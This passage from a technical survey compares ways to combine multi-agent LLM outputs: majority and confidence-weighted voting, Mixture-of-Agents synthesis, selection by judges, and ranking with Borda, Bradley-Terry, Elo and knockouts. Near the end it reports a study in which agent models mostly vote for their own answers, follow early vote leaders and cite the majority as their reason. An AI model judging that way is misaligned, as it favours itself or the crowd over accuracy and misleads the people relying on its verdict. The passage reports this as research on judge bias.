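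With a strong reasoning model, the discussion may not be worthwhile. For o3 at high effort, the best discussion format scored only 0.023 higher than no discussion, compared with 0.096 higher for GPT-4.1.

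## Should the orchestrator vote, pick one answer or write a new one?

The orchestrator can hold a vote only if a program can tell which answers are the same, which is easy for short answers like "Mercury" but hard for marketing plans. It can pick one answer even if no answers match, but the judge has to recognise the best one. To write a new answer, it needs a model that can tell the good parts of the candidates from the bad and write at least as well as the agents did.

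*The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model to combine solutions so that it can recover right answers that a vote misses. Of the three options, only writing a new answer can beat every candidate, but the result can also be worse than all of them. It also takes the most compute, because the model has to write a full answer after reading the candidates, while a judge only has to read them.

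### Voting on answers that don't match

The simplest way to keep equivalent answers from being counted separately is to standardize their formatting before the vote. For computer programs, *MARGIN* (2026) ignores differences in line endings and in blank lines at the start or end, but requires the rest to be identical. Two programs that differ only in their variable names therefore still count as different answers. Running the programs and grouping them by output avoids this, but no such test exists for a summary or an essay.

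Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, replace vote counting with a model's judgment. The program puts all the candidates into one prompt and asks the model which is most consistent with the rest. In one of their examples, the answer is a list of names and no two candidates give the same list. The model picks the list whose names appear most often across all the candidates. The method returns one candidate unchanged, so it is technically a selection, but the model chooses based on agreement rather than quality.

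Researchers at Google tested it with eight answers per question. In the table, "one answer" means the model always chose the most likely next token.

| | One answer | Counted vote | Model-read vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math, PaLM 2-L | 85.7% | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Competition math, PaLM 2-L | 30.8% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| School math, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.4% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| Competition math, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.2% | 38.0% | 38.1% |
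| Database queries, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.4% | 45.6% | 45.5% |
| Truthfulness of open answers, PaLM 2-L | 62.1% | not possible | 67.7% |

Having a model read the answers and pick the majority is almost as accurate as counting votes, and it still helps where votes can't be counted. For database queries, counting required running every query, while the model only read them. Shuffling the candidates hardly changed the results. Accuracy on school math fell when the model had to read 16 answers instead of eight, which Chen and colleagues attribute to long prompts and imperfect counting. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) adds that the extra model call takes time and may introduce the judge's own biases.

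Choosing an answer for a quality other than agreement sometimes works better. When the prompt asked for the most detailed summary of a government report instead of the most consistent one, the chosen summaries overlapped more with the experts' (42.4 against 40.2 on a standard word-overlap score). With that prompt, though, the method is no longer a vote and depends on the model's judgment of quality.

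### Votes weighted by confidence

An ordinary vote counts a guess as much as a well-founded answer. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, weight each answer by a confidence score $c_i$ that comes from the model itself:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}, \qquad \text{score}(a) = \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} w_i.$$

The orchestrator picks the answer with the highest score. $T$ controls how much confidence matters. A very large $T$ makes all the weights equal, so the result is an ordinary vote, while a very small $T$ selects the most confident answer.

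Weighting votes could greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If there are two possible answers and each independent sample is right 60% of the time, an ordinary vote needs about 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. Nine samples would be enough if right answers carried twice the weight of wrong ones.

Real confidence scores are far less informative. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested four kinds on nine open models of 2 to 123 billion parameters, using math, general knowledge and puzzle questions. Two are numbers the model states after answering. Another is the probability the model gave to its whole response. The last, P(True), is the probability the model gives to a "yes" token when asked whether its answer is right, so it requires access to token probabilities.

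| Confidence score | Ordinary votes needed to match ten weighted ones | Accuracy gain with ten votes | How often the right answer of a pair scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 11.1 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 14.4 | 0.4% | 56.1% |
| Probability of the response | 14.6 | 0.8% | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 18.6 | 1.1% | 62.3% |

Weighting votes reduces the number of samples needed more than it improves accuracy. With P(True), ten weighted votes did as well as about nineteen ordinary ones, but with equal numbers of votes, weighting improved accuracy by about 1% relative to the ordinary vote.

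The last column compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and it explains why the best-calibrated score in the test, the stated 0 or 1, helped the vote least. A score is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose a model is right on 95% of its attempts at easy questions and 5% at hard ones, and gives every easy answer a confidence of 0.95 and every hard one 0.05. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but all answers to the same question have the same weight, so weighting doesn't change the vote.

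#### Confidence that carries no information

Models' stated confidence often bunches near the top of the scale. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Qwen2.5-7B rated its confidence at 85 or more out of 100 for almost every answer, so the weighted vote was essentially the same as the plain one. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with the probability that 30 open models gave to their chosen option. The average correlation within a task was only 0.135. Adding criticism, approval or an irrelevant remark to the prompt raised stated confidence but weakened its link to that probability.

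Weighting votes by stated confidence helped in one test by Zhang and colleagues, where GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times. A plain vote scored 73.1%, a vote weighted by three levels of confidence 75.3%, and a vote weighted by a confidence rating from 0 to 10 78.3%. The prompt for the plain vote didn't ask for confidence, so part of the gain may come from the wording. Zhang and colleagues treat this small test as an illustration and advise first checking the confidence ratings on questions with known answers.

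Such a check is worth doing even for P(True). It was the best score in the Google test, but Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, found it slightly worse than a coin flip at separating right answers from wrong ones with Qwen3-1.7B at a high temperature. Training can also affect whether weighting helps. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), switching from a plain to a weighted vote changed accuracy by +1.5, +0.4 and −0.8 points across three training methods. Accuracy fell with the method that left the model using only a few distinct confidence values.

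In a team of different models, one model's 90% may mean less than another's 70%. *MARGIN* multiplies each stated confidence by a correction factor that depends on the model and on how confident it was, caps the result at 1, and adds up the corrected values behind each answer. Even correct values can mislead when added in this way. Suppose two agents that are right 60% of the time answer Venus and one that is right 90% of the time answers Mercury. Adding the confidences gives 1.2 for Venus and 0.9 for Mercury. If the agents err independently and no other answer is possible, Mercury is four times as likely, since

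$$0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036.$$

The right weights are the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 2.2 for the strong agent and 0.4 for each weaker one.

Agreement among samples can replace stated confidence as a way to weight votes. Sakai and colleagues drew 128 answers per question on MMLU-Pro, split them into 16 groups of eight, and treated each group as a voter. Groups whose samples agreed kept most of their vote, while divided groups passed most of theirs to groups with similar reasoning. This scored 42.2%, against 40.7% for a majority vote among the groups. Since they counted tied majority votes as wrong, some of the 1.5-point gain may come from breaking ties.

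### Mixture-of-Agents, layer by layer

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mixture-of-Agents, the best-known system for synthesis. In the standard version, six open models from different developers work in three layers.

In layer one, each model answers the user's question alone. A program then pastes the six answers and the original question into a new prompt, which asks for a single high-quality response and warns that some of the information "may be biased or incorrect". In layer two, the same six models each receive this prompt and write a new answer. The program pastes these six answers into the same prompt, and in layer three one model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, writes the final answer. This takes 13 model calls. In symbols, if $x_i$ is the input to layer $i$ and $A_{i,j}$ is model $j$ in that layer, then

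$$x_{i+1} = \bigoplus_{j=1}^{n} A_{i,j}(x_i) + x_1,$$

where $\bigoplus$ stands for wrapping the answers in the synthesis prompt and $+\,x_1$ for adding the original question. Wang and colleagues call the models that write the answers proposers and a model that combines them an aggregator.

The main test of Mixture-of-Agents was AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 everyday instructions. A GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from an earlier version of GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons won, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. Mixture-of-Agents scored 65.1%, against 57.5% for GPT-4o and 43.9% for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat alone. A cheaper version with two layers and a smaller final model scored 59.3%.

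They also had the final model select one of the six answers instead of writing a new one, and this did much worse. In one of their examples of synthesis, about the song "Smooth", one model's answer covered the mix of rock, pop and Latin music, another covered the collaboration between Rob Thomas and Santana, and a third included the song's twelve weeks at the top of the charts. The final answer contained all three. The judge gave it a preference score of 0.99, but the third model's answer also scored 0.99, so selecting that answer would have done as well here.

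Writing good candidates and combining them are different skills. WizardLM 8x22B was the best proposer in the tests but scored 52.9% as the aggregator, compared with 61.3% for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat.

### Several samples from the best model

Wang and colleagues credit the diversity of the models for much of the gain. With two layers and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat combining the answers, six different proposers scored 61.3%, while six samples from Qwen1.5-110B-Chat scored 56.7%. But their table of proposers also shows that WizardLM as the only proposer model scored 63.8% with the same aggregator, which is better than the mixture.

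In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced a mixture's six models with six samples from one model, WizardLM, and kept the prompt, the two layers and the aggregator the same. This arrangement, which they call Self-MoA, scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval, against 59.1% for the original mixture. A three-layer mixture reached 65.4% but needed 13 calls instead of seven.

The explanation is that a mixture includes weak models. WizardLM scored 53.1% alone and the other five between 25.4% and 43.9%. Li and colleagues tried about 70 combinations of proposers and temperatures on each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, code and math. They fitted an equation that predicts the final accuracy from the proposers' average accuracy and the variety of their answers:

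| Change in final accuracy | General knowledge | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more average accuracy | +2.6 points | +4.5 points | +4.7 points |
| One standard deviation more variety | +1.8 points | +1.4 points | +2.8 points |

Model diversity and average accuracy both help, but average accuracy matters more. Mixing models can still help when they are about equally good. Starting from 30 combined Qwen2-7B samples on general knowledge questions, adding a similarly strong Llama model raised accuracy by around 2 points, while adding a model that was 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

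Self-MoA depends on knowing which model is best for the task. When Li and colleagues combined the three benchmarks and used the model with the best average score for all of them, two of the 13 mixtures beat Self-MoA, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. With the best model for each benchmark, Self-MoA beat the best mixture by 3.8 points. On math, however, it scored 69.8%, only 0.2 points more than a single answer from the same model. The paper reports no majority vote on these benchmarks, though the answers would have been easy to count.

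### How good must the judge be?

The two papers both use synthesis but disagree about mixing models. Maryanskyy and colleagues propose that the answer depends on how well the orchestrator chooses. Let $M$ be the average quality of a team's candidates and $O$ the expected quality of its best candidate, which is what a perfect judge would return. They define the selector quality $s$ as the share of that gap that a judge captures:

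$$s = \frac{\text{quality of the chosen answer} - M}{O - M}.$$

Picking at random gives $s = 0$ and always picking the best gives $s = 1$. The expected result is then $M + s(O - M)$. A user could instead rely on the best single model, with an average quality that this formula calls $\text{best}$. The team does better if

$$s > s^* = \frac{\text{best} - M}{O - M}.$$

If the best model averages 0.70, the mixed team averages $M = 0.60$, and the team's best candidate averages 0.85, the threshold is $0.10/0.25 = 0.4$. With a judge at $s = 0.6$, the team scores 0.75 and beats the best model, but at $s = 0.2$ it scores only 0.65. The threshold rises if weak members lower $M$ without adding better answers, and if it exceeds 1, no judge can make the team beat the best model.

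#### The experiment on 42 tasks

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested this on 42 tasks in seven categories, including coding, fiction, ethics, science and summaries. Each team wrote three candidates. The score is the team's win rate against a single answer from Claude Opus, where 0.5 means they were equally good. The judges were Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The last column comes from a later check by two judges that took no part in the selection, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5.

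| Team | Method | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges pick one | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| The same | Agents vote for a candidate | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| The same | Claude Sonnet writes a synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Claude Opus | Judges pick one | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges pick one | 0.929 | 0.726 |

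Selection did better than synthesis on all 42 tasks, but the first column overstates its advantage because the judges who picked the winner also scored it. With independent judges, the gap between selection and voting shrank by 67%, between the mixed team and the three copies by 63%, and between selection and synthesis by 53%. (The paper reports these as drops in the win rates themselves, but the figures fit only the gaps.) The order of the methods stayed almost the same, and the mixed team still had an advantage, though a much smaller one.

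In this experiment, each agent voted for the candidate answer it thought best and could choose its own. The other votes in this report count matching answers, which was impossible here because the answers were open-ended. If all three agents preferred their own, the program picked one at random. The win rate of 0.496 therefore shows little about majority voting on questions with short answers.

The synthesis result also depends on which model wrote the text. Claude Sonnet wrote the syntheses, which were compared with answers from Claude Opus, a larger model. Selection only required Sonnet to identify a good answer from the stronger model, while synthesis required it to write one. Neither Opus nor GPT-5.4 was tested as the writer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of synthesis from the effect of using a weaker writer.

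The strongest result came from an unplanned comparison, in which the weaker Claude Haiku replaced GPT-5.4 in the team of models. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak candidate makes the best one easier to recognise. But the swap also removed GPT-5.4, and they didn't test each model alone, so it is too early to add weak models on purpose.

### Do copies of one model give a judge nothing to choose from?

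The threshold formula assumes that copies of one model produce answers of equal quality, so no judge can gain by choosing among them. Maryanskyy and colleagues support this with results from a team of three copies of Opus. Its win rate stayed near 0.5, and the independent judges declared a tie in every one of its comparisons. But those judges often declared ties overall, so they may have missed differences in quality. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared a tie in 76.7% of all its comparisons and GPT-4o-mini in 99.6%, which is why they dropped GPT-4o-mini from the main check.

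The assumption is false on questions with a right answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič's thirty copies of one model often produced a right answer that the vote did not select. In Sakai and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate of the 16 groups scored 35.8%, and at least one group was right on 44.7% of the questions. By the definition above, the majority vote's score of 40.7% corresponds to a selector quality of at least 0.55, and the 42.2% achieved by passing votes on corresponds to at least 0.72. These gains came entirely from choosing among samples of one small model.

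If copies also have a gap between their average and their best answer, the mixed team has to beat a harder rival. Write $O_c$ for the expected quality of the best answer among the copies. If the judge is equally good with both teams, the threshold becomes

$$s^* = \frac{\text{best} - M}{(O - M) - (O_c - \text{best})}.$$

In the example, suppose the best of several copies averages 0.80, against 0.70 for one copy. The threshold rises from 0.4 to $0.10/(0.25 - 0.10) = 0.67$. A judge with $s = 0.6$ would then get 0.75 from the mixed team but 0.76 from the copies, so using the original formula would mean wrongly choosing the mixed team.

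Maryanskyy and colleagues also assume that synthesis captures none of the gap, with $s$ near zero. That fits their own result but not the results the assumption is meant to explain. The six models in Li and colleagues' mixture averaged 37.3% on AlpacaEval, so if $s$ were 0, their synthesis should have scored about 37%. It scored 59.1%, six points above the best member. WizardLM scored 53.1% alone, while six copies of it reached 60.2% when a model picked the most consistent answer and 65.7% with synthesis. The formula is useful for thinking about selection from a mixed team, but it doesn't settle the dispute between the two Mixture-of-Agents papers.

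### Where a new answer beats the best candidate

Several other studies find that synthesis works better, mostly on tasks where an answer has many parts. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares a system that writes a new answer from several agents' work with a version that picks one agent's answer. Synthesis did better overall, and by a large margin on deep research, where agents write long reports. One report may have the best evidence on costs and another the best on safety, so picking one loses the other's evidence. The two versions were much closer on search tasks with a single fact to find, because each agent had usually either found the fact or missed it.

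*Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports the same pattern. Synthesis was significantly better than selection on HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against physician-written criteria, but only competitive with the best other methods on competition math. Where a vote was possible, the synthesis disagreed with it on 5% to 7% of questions and was right in 82% to 86% of those cases, for a net gain of at least three percentage points of accuracy over voting.

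These results and the 42-task experiment measure different things. The finance benchmark scores answers against a list of criteria, which rewards coverage. The judges in the 42-task experiment compared two whole answers, so a text that covered more but read worse could lose. The prompt is less likely to explain the difference, since Maryanskyy and colleagues followed the Mixture-of-Agents procedure. The strength of the competing model also matters. On AlpacaEval, the combined answers had to beat an old GPT-4, and the aggregator was one of the better models in its team. In the 42-task experiment, a mid-sized model had to beat Claude Opus.

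Whether a vote works better than a written answer also depends on whether the agents reasoned before answering. *Enhancing Reasoning with Collaboration and Memory* (Michelman, Baratalipour and Abueg, 2025), a Google DeepMind study with Gemini 1.0 models, replaced the vote with an agent that reads all the answers, reasons about them and gives a final one. This helped a lot when the agents had answered without any reasoning. On a task about tracking objects that people swap, Gemini Ultra rose from 17% to 37%. Much of that gain probably comes from the summarising agent solving the problem itself, which the other agents had no chance to do. When the agents had reasoned step by step first, the vote scored 83% and the summarising agent 82%. With worked examples in the agents' prompts, the vote was far ahead, at 90% against 62%.

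#### Synthesis or a fresh attempt?

A model that writes a new answer from four candidates is also making a fifth attempt at the question. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) separates the effect of reading the candidates from that of the extra attempt by giving the same model the question with and without the four solutions, each cut off at its first answer. When all four candidates were wrong, the model answered correctly 15.5% of the time with them and 27.7% without them, so reading wrong answers lowered its accuracy. When at least two candidates were right, reading them raised accuracy by 29 points.

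In those easier cases, though, a vote scored 96.0% and the synthesis scored 88.7%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the vote needed no further model call. When exactly one candidate was right, the synthesis seemed to help, but the evidence was inconclusive.

For short answers, this suggests voting when several candidates agree. When they all differ, another independent attempt is at least as sensible as a synthesis, although nobody has tested that rule directly. A few correct answers synthesized from wrong candidates are weak evidence for synthesis, because a fresh attempt might also have produced some of them. *Compute as Teacher* reports such cases on about 1% of questions.

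A synthesiser may do better if it can read more than the agents' final answers. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) trains a model to combine parallel agents' full records of work. The model beat majority voting on eight of nine datasets, and in some cases it made another tool call to check a claim before answering.

#### What a judge can check

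Selection has practical advantages that accuracy scores don't show. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) argues that selection is easier to train than synthesis, because the trainer can check every candidate in advance and reward the model for picking a right one, whereas each synthesised answer needs a new check. The paper also cites earlier work in which synthesised answers often copied one of the inputs, in which case the extra writing added nothing.

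The same problem appears when the system is in use. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver for visual puzzles whose judge may write a new solution when every candidate is flawed. The judge writes a finished grid rather than a program, so the system can't run the solution against the puzzle's examples, and a miscounted square can go unnoticed. Builders who allow new answers should have the judge write them in a form that the same tests can check, and keep the best candidate in case the new answer fails.

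## How should the candidates be ranked?

An orchestrator only has to find the best candidate if it returns just one, but it has to rank them if it shows a user the top three or drops weak drafts before synthesis. It can score each candidate separately, compare candidates two at a time, have one judge read the whole list, or have every agent rank all the candidates on a ballot.

The table shows how many judge calls each method needs for eight candidates and eight agents. It also shows how many candidates the judges read in total, because a call that covers eight answers uses more tokens than a call that covers one.

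| Method | Model calls | Candidates read | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 | 8 | Wrong answers score almost as high as right ones |
| Every pair | 28 | 56 | Position and length sway the verdicts |
| Four random opponents each | 16 | 32 | Some candidates draw easier opponents |
| Knockout | 7 | 14 | One bad verdict removes the best candidate |
| One judge, whole list | 1 | 8 | A single verdict decides everything |
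| Ballots | 8 | 64 | Agents favour their own answers |

Comparing every pair of $N$ candidates takes $N(N-1)/2$ calls, or 190 for twenty candidates. A single judge needs one call, and for the other methods the number of calls grows linearly with $N$.

### Scores, pairs, lists and ballots

Scoring each candidate separately is simple but often unreliable. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge of solutions to difficult programming problems, using solutions whose correctness was already known. The model was right 86% of the time when it compared two solutions side by side. When it judged each solution alone, it was right 59% of the time, because it approved many of the wrong solutions along with the right ones.

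Given enough calls, scoring candidates separately can match comparing them in pairs. On the 64 hardest problems, a random candidate from a pool of 20 was right 11% of the time. Scoring each candidate 14 times, which took 280 calls, raised that to 26%. Comparing each candidate with four others reached 23% in 40 calls. Zhou and colleagues used a denser round of comparisons only on later pools, after the model had rewritten the solutions in response to the judge's criticism. Their full system solved 50% of the hard problems in about 285 calls, while a rival that revised its solutions and scored them separately solved 41% in 300. Around three points of that nine-point gap come from having better candidates to choose from.

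Ranking candidates by pairwise comparison doesn't require comparing every pair. In *Joint Consistency*, Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026) group solutions by final answer and compare a few from each group, so the compute required depends on the number of different answers. On hard math problems, comparing only the four most frequent answers beat weighted voting. They add that a comparison takes little compute for its length, because the judge reads two solutions but writes only a few tokens.

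*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which ranks coding agents' attempts to train the model, uses the Swiss system from chess tournaments. Each round pairs candidates with similar numbers of wins. Ranking sixteen candidates takes six rounds of eight matches, or 48 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

A judge that reads the whole list at once needs the fewest model calls. In *GenSelect* (2025), a reasoning model reads summaries of several solutions to a math problem and picks one. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), which describes the winning entry in an AI math competition, reports that comparing several solutions worked significantly better than judging each alone. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* trains small models to do the same. Long lists are harder to judge, as in the Google experiments on model-read voting, so an orchestrator with 64 candidates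 can split them into eight groups of eight and then compare the eight winners, for a total of nine calls.

Agents can judge the candidates themselves by voting. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) asks each run of the model for several answers in order of preference, so second choices also count. Sakai and colleagues describe the gains over ordinary voting as modest.

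### Turning ballots and comparisons into an order

Suppose nine agents rank four draft answers, A to D.

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C | D |
| 3 | C | B | D | A |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |

If only first choices count, A wins with four votes, although five of the nine agents rank it last. The Borda count gives each candidate 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for a fourth. B then wins with 20 points, ahead of C with 17, A with 12 and D with 5.

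*Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency* tests the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and mean reciprocal rank. Instant-runoff voting removes the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers its ballots to the next choice on each. Here it removes D, then B, whose two ballots go to C, and C beats A by five to four. Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 point for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and ¼ for fourth, which puts B narrowly ahead of C (5.50 to 5.33). The same ballots can therefore produce different winners under different rules. Borda seems the most sensible choice in this example because its winner, B, would also beat each of the others in a two-way vote.

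Near-duplicates can distort the Borda count. If the pool also contained two slightly worse copies of C, each ranked right behind it on every ballot, C would win by 35 points to 32, even though every agent still ranked B and C in the same order as before. Agents running the same model often produce near-duplicates, so the orchestrator should merge them before counting. Yao and colleagues get the same effect by averaging over all solutions that give the same answer.

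#### The Bradley-Terry model

A Borda score is the number of times a ballot places a candidate above another one, so an orchestrator can score pairwise verdicts in the same way by counting wins. This works if every candidate meets every other. When each candidate meets only a few opponents, three wins against weak ones look better than two wins and a loss against strong ones. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) ranks a model's solutions while others are still running and always uses the current best, worst and median solutions as opponents, so a raw win rate would partly measure which opponents a solution met.

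The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every candidate $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

Two candidates of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 1 in strength gives the stronger candidate a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Suppose A beats B in three of four comparisons and B beats C in three of four. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, which is a lead of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The leads add up, so the model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 9 to 1, a 90% chance, even if the two are never compared.

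A program fits the model by searching for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Zhou and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side. They also add a small penalty on large strengths, because a candidate that won every match would otherwise get an infinite strength.

The model can't represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies such cycles. If each preference is equally strong, the best fit gives all three candidates the same strength, which is reasonable but leaves the orchestrator without a winner.

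#### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on a different scale and update it after every match. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the ratings, candidate $i$'s expected score is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}, \qquad R_i \leftarrow R_i + k\,(S_i - E_i),$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $k$ sets the size of the steps. With $k = 32$, two newcomers at 1200 move to 1216 and 1184 after their match. A candidate that beats one newcomer and then loses to another ends at 1199, while one that loses first and then wins ends at 1201. Order matters slightly in Elo, whereas the Bradley-Terry model uses all results at once. Elo suits a pool that keeps growing, since a new result changes only two numbers. For a fixed pool, Bradley-Terry makes better use of the same verdicts.

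### How errors compound in a knockout

A knockout pairs the candidates at random, keeps each winner and repeats until one is left. Suppose that one of eight candidates is correct and that the judge picks the correct one 80% of the time when it meets a wrong one. The correct candidate has to win three matches in a row, so it comes out on top with probability

$$0.8^3 = 0.51.$$

Making each match the best of three judgments raises the strongest candidate's chance of winning a match to $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$, and of winning the tournament to $0.896^3$, or 72%. That takes at most 21 calls instead of 7. Comparing every pair once and choosing the candidate with the most wins takes 28 calls and picks the strongest candidate about 65% of the time.

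The best-of-three figure holds only if the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge always returns the same verdict on the same pair, the figure stays at 51%. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) suggests that repetition helps only a little in practice. In a knockout among solutions to math problems, judging each pair eight times instead of once raised accuracy from 88.2% to 88.7% with one judge model and from 90.0% to 90.4% with another. Elo ratings did slightly but consistently better than the knockout for both models, but needed many more comparisons. If repeated verdicts tend to agree, it's better to use extra calls on new opponents or a different judge.

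Yao and colleagues show how a knockout tournament can go wrong on a competition problem whose answer is 254. Six models gave the answers 2, 254, 128, 128, 0 and 4. A vote selected 128. Separate scoring selected 0, because the judge gave that solution a perfect score and every other one 0.2 or less. In the knockout, 254 lost a close match to 128 in the second round, and 2 won the tournament. Combining the judge's preferences over all the pairs selected 254. Yao and colleagues picked this case to illustrate their method, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

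A lone correct candidate is also the hardest case. If each of the eight candidates is independently right 40% of the time, a single-judgment knockout with the same judge returns a right answer 82% of the time. That falls to 55% if the judge is right only 60% of the time. With candidates this accurate, a majority vote would usually fail if the wrong agents all gave the same answer.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove a general version. If each of $N$ candidates is right with probability $p_{\text{gen}}$, and a single judgment favours the right candidate with probability $p_{\text{comp}} > 0.5$, then a knockout with $K$ judgments per match fails with probability at most

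$$(1 - p_{\text{gen}})^N + \lceil \log_2 N \rceil\, e^{-2K(p_{\text{comp}} - 0.5)^2}.$$

The left part is the chance that no candidate is right. The right part adds up the chance of a wrong verdict over the rounds. Both shrink to zero as $N$ and $K$ grow, even if the right answer is rare, but only if the judge picks the right candidate more than half the time in every pairing of a right and a wrong one. If the judge usually prefers even one wrong solution to a right one, the guarantee fails, and repeating the judgment $K$ times makes the mistake more likely.

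On the GPQA science questions, the accuracy of a mixture of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B rose from 45% with one candidate to 55% with a knockout among 64. QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 60% to 72% with 16 candidates on a harder subset. For the mixture, a knockout among eight candidates with four judgments per match beat a vote among 64, using 36 calls instead of 64. With Llama alone, the knockout didn't consistently beat voting. It also improved accuracy more on engineering questions than on philosophy questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that a judge can check one argument against another but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

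They also tried a league, in which each candidate's score is its average win rate, and it did about as well as the knockout. With 16 candidates, comparing each one with four or five random others worked as well as comparing it with all fifteen.

### Order, length and authorship

Model judges tend to favour a candidate for its place in the prompt, for its length, or because they wrote it themselves. These errors are worse than random ones because averaging more judgments doesn't remove them.

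To correct for position bias, the orchestrator can show the judge each pair in both orders, or at least pick the order at random. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the better candidate comes first and 70% when it comes second. A random order gives 80% accuracy. Asking in both orders and flipping a coin when the verdicts differ also gives 80%, but takes twice as many judge calls. The benefit of asking in both orders is that split verdicts identify the doubtful pairs, which are 34% of the total if the two verdicts are independent, and the orchestrator can send only those to another judge.

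Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* ranked 20 models by comparing their answers in a full round-robin. When it adjusted the Bradley-Terry fit for length, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 68.4% to 86.3%. Those rankings covered many questions, but an orchestrator with a few candidates for one question has too little data to estimate the effect of length, so it is simpler to give the agents a length limit.

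The remedy for self-preference is to use judges that did not write any of the candidates. Maryanskyy and colleagues did this in their 42-task experiment and also randomised the order of the candidates. Their judges still disagreed widely. The mixed team's win rate was 96% with Claude Sonnet as judge, 76% with GPT-5-mini and 60% with DeepSeek. The judges' average agreement was 0.095, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a single judge, the result would have depended heavily on which model was used.

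*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when the agents that write the answers also vote on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 worked on GPQA questions. At each step, an agent could vote for an existing answer or write a new one, which restarted the vote. By default, agents couldn't see who had written an answer or how the others had voted. The researchers then revealed one of these at a time.

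| | Default | Authors visible | Running votes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 votes for its own answer | 81.0% | 88.4% | – |
| GPT-5's answer wins | 29.8% | 40.9% | – |
| Vote ends in a tie | 14.1% | 23.2% | – |
| The answer with the first vote wins | 54.1% | – | 67.8% |

When names were visible, all 46 ties involved at least one agent voting for itself, and 43 involved two or more. When votes were visible, agents followed the early leader and sometimes said they chose it because it had the majority. These results don't establish that accuracy fell, but they are a reason to keep votes secret and hide names, which needs no extra resources.

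Hiding names has a limited effect on self-voting. GPT-5 voted for itself 81% of the time even when the answers were anonymous. A stronger rule would bar agents from voting for their own answers, or have only models that didn't take part do the voting.

The default system answered 87.4% of the questions correctly. The best single model answered 85.9% correctly, a difference that Tian and colleagues found was not statistically significant. At least one agent was right on 95.5%, so a perfect judge would have scored about eight points higher than the default system. On one question, three agents answered that a telescope instrument could detect three of six listed stars. Claude gave the right answer, two, because it accounted for one star being too bright for the detector. The system chose Gemini's wrong answer and described its reasoning as comprehensive.

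### A tournament of ideas

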